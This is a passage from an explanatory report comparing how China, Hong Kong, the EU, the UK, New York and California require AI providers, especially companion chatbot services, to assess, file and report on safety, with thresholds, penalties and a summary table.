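The provider of a large model must also go through repeated consultations and tests with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this step. A provider therefore cannot look up how many rounds to expect, and would be unwise to announce a launch date before the rounds are over.

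Providers must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. Read literally, this rule would require a provider that updates its filter keywords weekly under GB/T 45654-2025 to report a change almost every week. The local office may not want that many reports, but the provider should get the office's answer in writing.

The CAC periodically publishes each algorithm's name, category, owner, product, purpose and filing number, but not the self-assessment. Users can therefore check that a chatbot has a filing number, but not how well it did in its tests. By November 2025, the CAC had listed 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. About 67% of the entries were generative AI services, and another 20% were algorithms that supply generative AI to businesses.

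Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. A rough calculation suggests that this doubt applies less to the human part of the standard's test of answers than to some other parts of a filing. The human part covers at least 1,600 answers, which would take one person about 27 hours at a minute each. A government that considers the matter important could pay for repeating it once for all of the roughly 3,900 generative AI services on the list, since that would take about 60 people working for a year, or two for each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions.

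Training data is much harder to verify. Under the reference method, people check at least 4,000 items for each medium, and software checks at least a tenth of all the data. An outside office could not repeat the software check on a large model's training data without the company's computers and cooperation, so it has to rely on the company's records.

A provider that fails to file may be unable to launch a service or may have to withdraw an existing one. Pi and colleagues add that it can face fines and that, in extreme cases, the individuals responsible can face criminal charges. Some app stores now refuse to list an app without a filing number, so providers that want to reach phone users can hardly avoid filing. Shenzhen also rewards filing with subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, which may give companies a financial reason to file early and frequently.

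### What "recommended" means in practice

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. Under China's Standardization Law, "mandatory standards must be implemented", whereas the state only encourages the adoption of recommended ones (English text from AppInChina). The "T" in the standard's number shows that it is recommended. Mandatory standards usually begin with "GB" alone, as Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains.

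The standard is less optional than that suggests. Its introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and Pi and colleagues call it a "de facto compliance benchmark" for registering large models. Its 2024 forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, was more direct. AGORA's copy tells providers that are filing to assess themselves by the document's methods and submit the report.

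Suppose a provider's model has a qualified rate of 85%, five points below the standard's minimum. The provider has not broken a mandatory standard, but it needs a filing to launch, and the officials who handle the filing are likely to compare its figures with that minimum. The provider could argue that its test is stricter, for example because it used harder questions, but the officials do not have to agree. Most providers will find it easier to run the standard's test as written and submit any better test alongside it.

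The rules on labelling AI-generated content, by contrast, are based on a mandatory standard, so a provider that omits the required label from a generated video cannot defend itself by pointing to a better method of its own.

The translators at CSET doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the final text of GB/T 45654-2025, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. The final text is much more detailed than the draft on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) similarly says it is unclear how closely companies will follow the whole group of Chinese standards on generative AI.

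The doubt is reasonable for rules that slow a company down and that outsiders cannot easily check. It is weaker for the tests of a model's answers, which officials can repeat. Large companies can also probably meet the pass marks, because Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the drafters, and companies seldom help to write a standard that their own products would fail. Their involvement may make the standard more realistic, but it may also have kept the pass marks low.

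Late publication makes the rules hard to follow for small companies without contacts on the drafting committee. The authorities issued the standard in April 2025 but did not put the full text online until 30 June, which left providers four months to prepare. They also finalised two companion standards in April, one on annotation and one on training data. As of December 2025, CSET had not seen a public copy of either final text.

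The standard could become stricter in the next few years. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn technical guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They say China's binding AI rules have so far aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content. But they describe a September 2025 risk framework, published by the committee behind GB/T 45654-2025, that discusses nuclear, biological and chemical weapons at some length. Adding that material to a future version of the standard would fill an obvious gap in the current list of 31 risks. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to cover monitoring and assessing AI risks, which gives regulators stronger legal authority.

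Published enforcement figures mostly concern harmful content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a nationwide campaign removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The targets included face-swapping accounts and AI agents with sexual content accessible to minors. These figures show that the authorities are willing to act on what users see, but they do not include how many self-assessments officials rejected or found to be false, which would be better evidence on the translators' question.

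The campaign also varied from place to place. Regulators in Beijing told platforms to improve detection of new variants of banned material, while those in Shanghai pressed them to carry out internal audits. Providers with the same product may therefore get different instructions from their local offices.

### The rules on human-like services

Since 15 July 2026, providers of AI companions and similar services in China have had a second assessment to complete. The new rules add to the 2023 measures, so a companion service may need both an algorithm filing and a separate safety assessment. City-Yuwa's translation lists the occasions on which a provider must assess the service and send a report to the provincial internet office:

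- it launches a human-like service or adds such functions to an existing one;
- new technology or a new application changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service poses a risk that could affect national security or the public interest;
- the national authorities specify another occasion, or an internet office at provincial level or above orders an assessment.

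Latham & Watkins read the first of these as requiring the assessment before launch. Reaching either user number is enough, so the provider of an app with 120,000 registered users must assess the service if 100,000 of them are active each month. There is no higher threshold, so growth from 100,000 monthly users to 20 million would not trigger another assessment on the basis of size, although the app's problems could change completely.

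The trigger for significant changes also leaves a gap, because it depends on new technology or applications. A provider could use its existing methods to make a companion more affectionate, which might increase users' emotional dependence without meeting that condition. It would be safer for the provider to treat any change to the companion's personality, memory or crisis responses as a reason to reassess, and to ask the provincial office whether it wants a report.

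The report must concentrate on seven subjects:

- safety measures;
- the handling of training data;
- how the service recognises users in extreme situations, responds and intervenes;
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service;
- protection for minors, older people and similar groups;
- complaints and what the provider did about them;
- corrections to major safety problems that the provider found or the authorities pointed out.

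The report's third subject covers intent recognition, but the rules set no minimum recall for it. A provider could describe its detection system in detail without revealing that the system misses half of the users who are in danger. Officials can learn more from the figures on age and length of use. These could show that many users are under 18 and spend several hours a day with a companion, a problem that no description of a filter would reveal.

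The provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year and checks the facts. If a provider has not assessed its service as the rules require, the office can order a new assessment. It can also inspect the company in person if it considers this necessary. The authorities also check algorithm filings once a year. A companion app may change its model several times between annual reviews, so the provider's own reassessments matter more than the yearly review.

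Officials can first issue a warning or public criticism, order the provider to make corrections and require it to stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they can close the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and has harmful consequences, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. These penalties apply where no other law sets one.

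The highest fine works out to 2 yuan per user for an app with 100,000 monthly users, and 0.01 yuan per user for one with 20 million. For large companies, closure or removal from app stores is a greater threat. App stores must check a companion app's assessment and filing, and can refuse, suspend or delete the app. According to Xinhua, the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have begun rechecking apps they had already listed, as part of the wider campaign against AI misuse.

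The rules changed the market before any fine became public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created companions from their chatbots Doubao and Qwen shortly before the rules took effect. One reason may be that a provider can test a few characters of its own but would struggle to assess every character its users create.

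That caution hurt some users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. A provider that closes a companion service should plan for such users, because suddenly losing a companion can harm someone who depends on it. The rules require advance notice of a closure where possible, but notice alone may not be enough to prevent that harm.

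The 2023 measures expressly apply to foreign providers, but the 2026 rules do not mention them. Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the 2026 rules apply to companies serving Chinese users from abroad.

### Hong Kong's voluntary guideline

The mainland's filing rules do not cover a service offered only in Hong Kong. The city's Digital Policy Office published a guideline on generative AI in April 2025, with advice for developers, service providers and users. The guideline is voluntary. It does not require providers to file anything and sets no penalty for ignoring it, but Hong Kong's ordinary laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply.

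The guideline's advice on filtering input is sound, but it gives outsiders little to check. A Hong Kong provider that wants to show customers how well its filters work could use the mainland standard's method of counting failures, replacing the political questions with ones suited to its own service. Customers could then compare the results from year to year, which would be more useful to them than a statement that the provider follows the guideline.

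### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its main assessment duties on developers of powerful models and of systems for high-risk uses. The provider of an ordinary chatbot built on another company's model may fall into neither group, but it still has to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. That duty starts on 2 August 2026, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

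Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the results of their evaluations, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

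A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show compliance another way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing severe risks and gives the AI Office a report on each model around its release. The report covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases.

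Under the European approach, the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify that choice, whereas China sets the same pass mark for every provider. The European approach can deal with dangers that no question bank covers, but companies' reports are harder to compare when each company has chosen its own limits. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

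The EU has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to a European Commission notice from that month. Providers of general image generators should keep evidence of how well their filters stop such pictures, since a single successful request may raise the question of whether the safeguards were adequate. Prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million.

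Providers of high-risk systems have more time because the amendment containing the nudification ban also postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The earlier date applies to systems used in areas such as recruitment and education, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider will have to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, in some cases with an outside body. A product designed to rank job applicants is probably high-risk, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because a manager asks it about an applicant.

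### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly with social networks and search engines in mind, but it regulates services by their features. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom explained that the Act covers a generative AI chatbot service if users can share generated text, images or characters with other users, or if the chatbot searches several websites or databases. A service that generates pornography must check users' ages.

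As first passed, the Act did not cover chatbots that only talk to one user at a time and do none of these things. That is a strange gap in safety, because a private conversation with a companion chatbot can be more dangerous than a shared picture. In February 2026, the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Providers should check which changes have taken effect before they rely on the old gap.

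A provider under the Act must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content that is harmful to them. A new service must complete its first assessment within three months of launch, whereas a Chinese service must do so before launch. Before making a significant change to the service's design or operation, the British provider must also assess that change. This trigger is broader than the Chinese rule on human-like services because the change need not involve new technology. It would cover a change that made an AI companion more affectionate, if that affected the risks the Act deals with.

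Most providers only have to give Ofcom their assessments if it asks, though the largest must send a copy. Ofcom therefore sees fewer assessments in advance than the Chinese regulator does. For a bad assessment, it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $5 billion, more than 160,000 times the highest fine in the Chinese rules on companions.

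### US state laws on companion chatbots

The United States has no federal equivalent of these assessments, so the duties depend on the state. Duball notes that several state legislatures have passed laws on disclosure and user safety for chatbots. New York and California were among the first, and their laws focus on suicide and self-harm.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a companion service to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. The service must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. China's 2026 rules require a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. New York's law does not require providers to file an assessment, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

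California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. A provider may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish details of that protocol on its website. From July 2027, it must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times the service referred users to crisis help and how the service detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The report must not identify anyone.

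The number of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose two services with a million users each report 5,000 referrals. One may have recognised nearly all of its 5,000 users in danger. The other may have sent 4,500 of its referrals to people writing essays or song lyrics, and missed thousands of users in danger. California would learn more if providers also published their recall on a common set of test conversations. It does require evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts, which may discourage the crudest keyword filters.

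California's law lets users harmed by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can sue even if officials do nothing. But a user rarely knows what a filter missed in other people's conversations, so private lawsuits are a poor way to discover a weakness that affects thousands of users.

### Where the law asks for a process and where for a result

The Chinese standard sets the clearest numerical requirements of any of these regimes, through its qualified rate and its limits on refusals. The bans and labelling rules also concern results, but without percentages. A nudification app is illegal in the EU however carefully its provider assessed it, and a generated video in China needs a label even if the provider has an excellent labelling procedure.

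Most of the other duties concern a process. The Chinese rules on AI companions require a report on how the service handles crises, the European code requires a framework and a model report, and the British Act requires a suitable risk assessment. New York and California both require a protocol, and California also requires a count of referrals. A regulator can confirm that each document exists and makes sense, but the filter it describes may still work badly.

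Duties to assess and report are easier to justify when services differ greatly, because no single pass mark could suit a biology assistant, a companion app and a cooking app. A provider that has to file only a description can still attach its recall, its false positive rate and the results for its worst category, with the number of test cases behind each figure. If something later goes wrong, those figures will be better evidence of reasonable care than the description alone. They could also be used against the provider if it knew about a serious weakness and did nothing, so it should record what it decided to fix and by when.

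The table sets out the main duties in late 2026. The fines are maximums.

| Rules | Who must assess | When | What the provider files | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 measures | Providers of public generative AI services, in practice | Before launch; changes to the filing within ten working days | Self-assessment and details of the algorithm and product; test sets and keyword list for large models | CAC and its local offices | No launch, removal, fines; prosecution in extreme cases |
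| China, 2026 rules | Providers of human-like services | Launch, significant change, 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, serious risk, or on order | Safety assessment report | Provincial internet offices, yearly; app stores check before listing | 200,000 yuan; closure |
| Hong Kong guideline | Nobody by law | Provider's choice | Nothing | Nobody under the guideline | None under the guideline |
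| EU, models with systemic risk | Developers of the models | Around release and throughout the model's life | Model report under the code; reports of serious incidents | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Before sale, once the duties apply in 2027 and 2028 | Declaration of conformity; registration for many systems | The provider or an outside body, then national authorities | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
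| UK, Online Safety Act | Services with the features that the Act covers | Within three months of launch and before significant changes | A copy from the largest services; from others on request | Ofcom | 10% of revenue or £18 million |
| New York | No formal assessment; companion services need a protocol | While the service operates | Nothing routinely | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California | No formal assessment; companion services need a published protocol | While the service operates | Yearly report from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention receives the reports; courts hear users' claims | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
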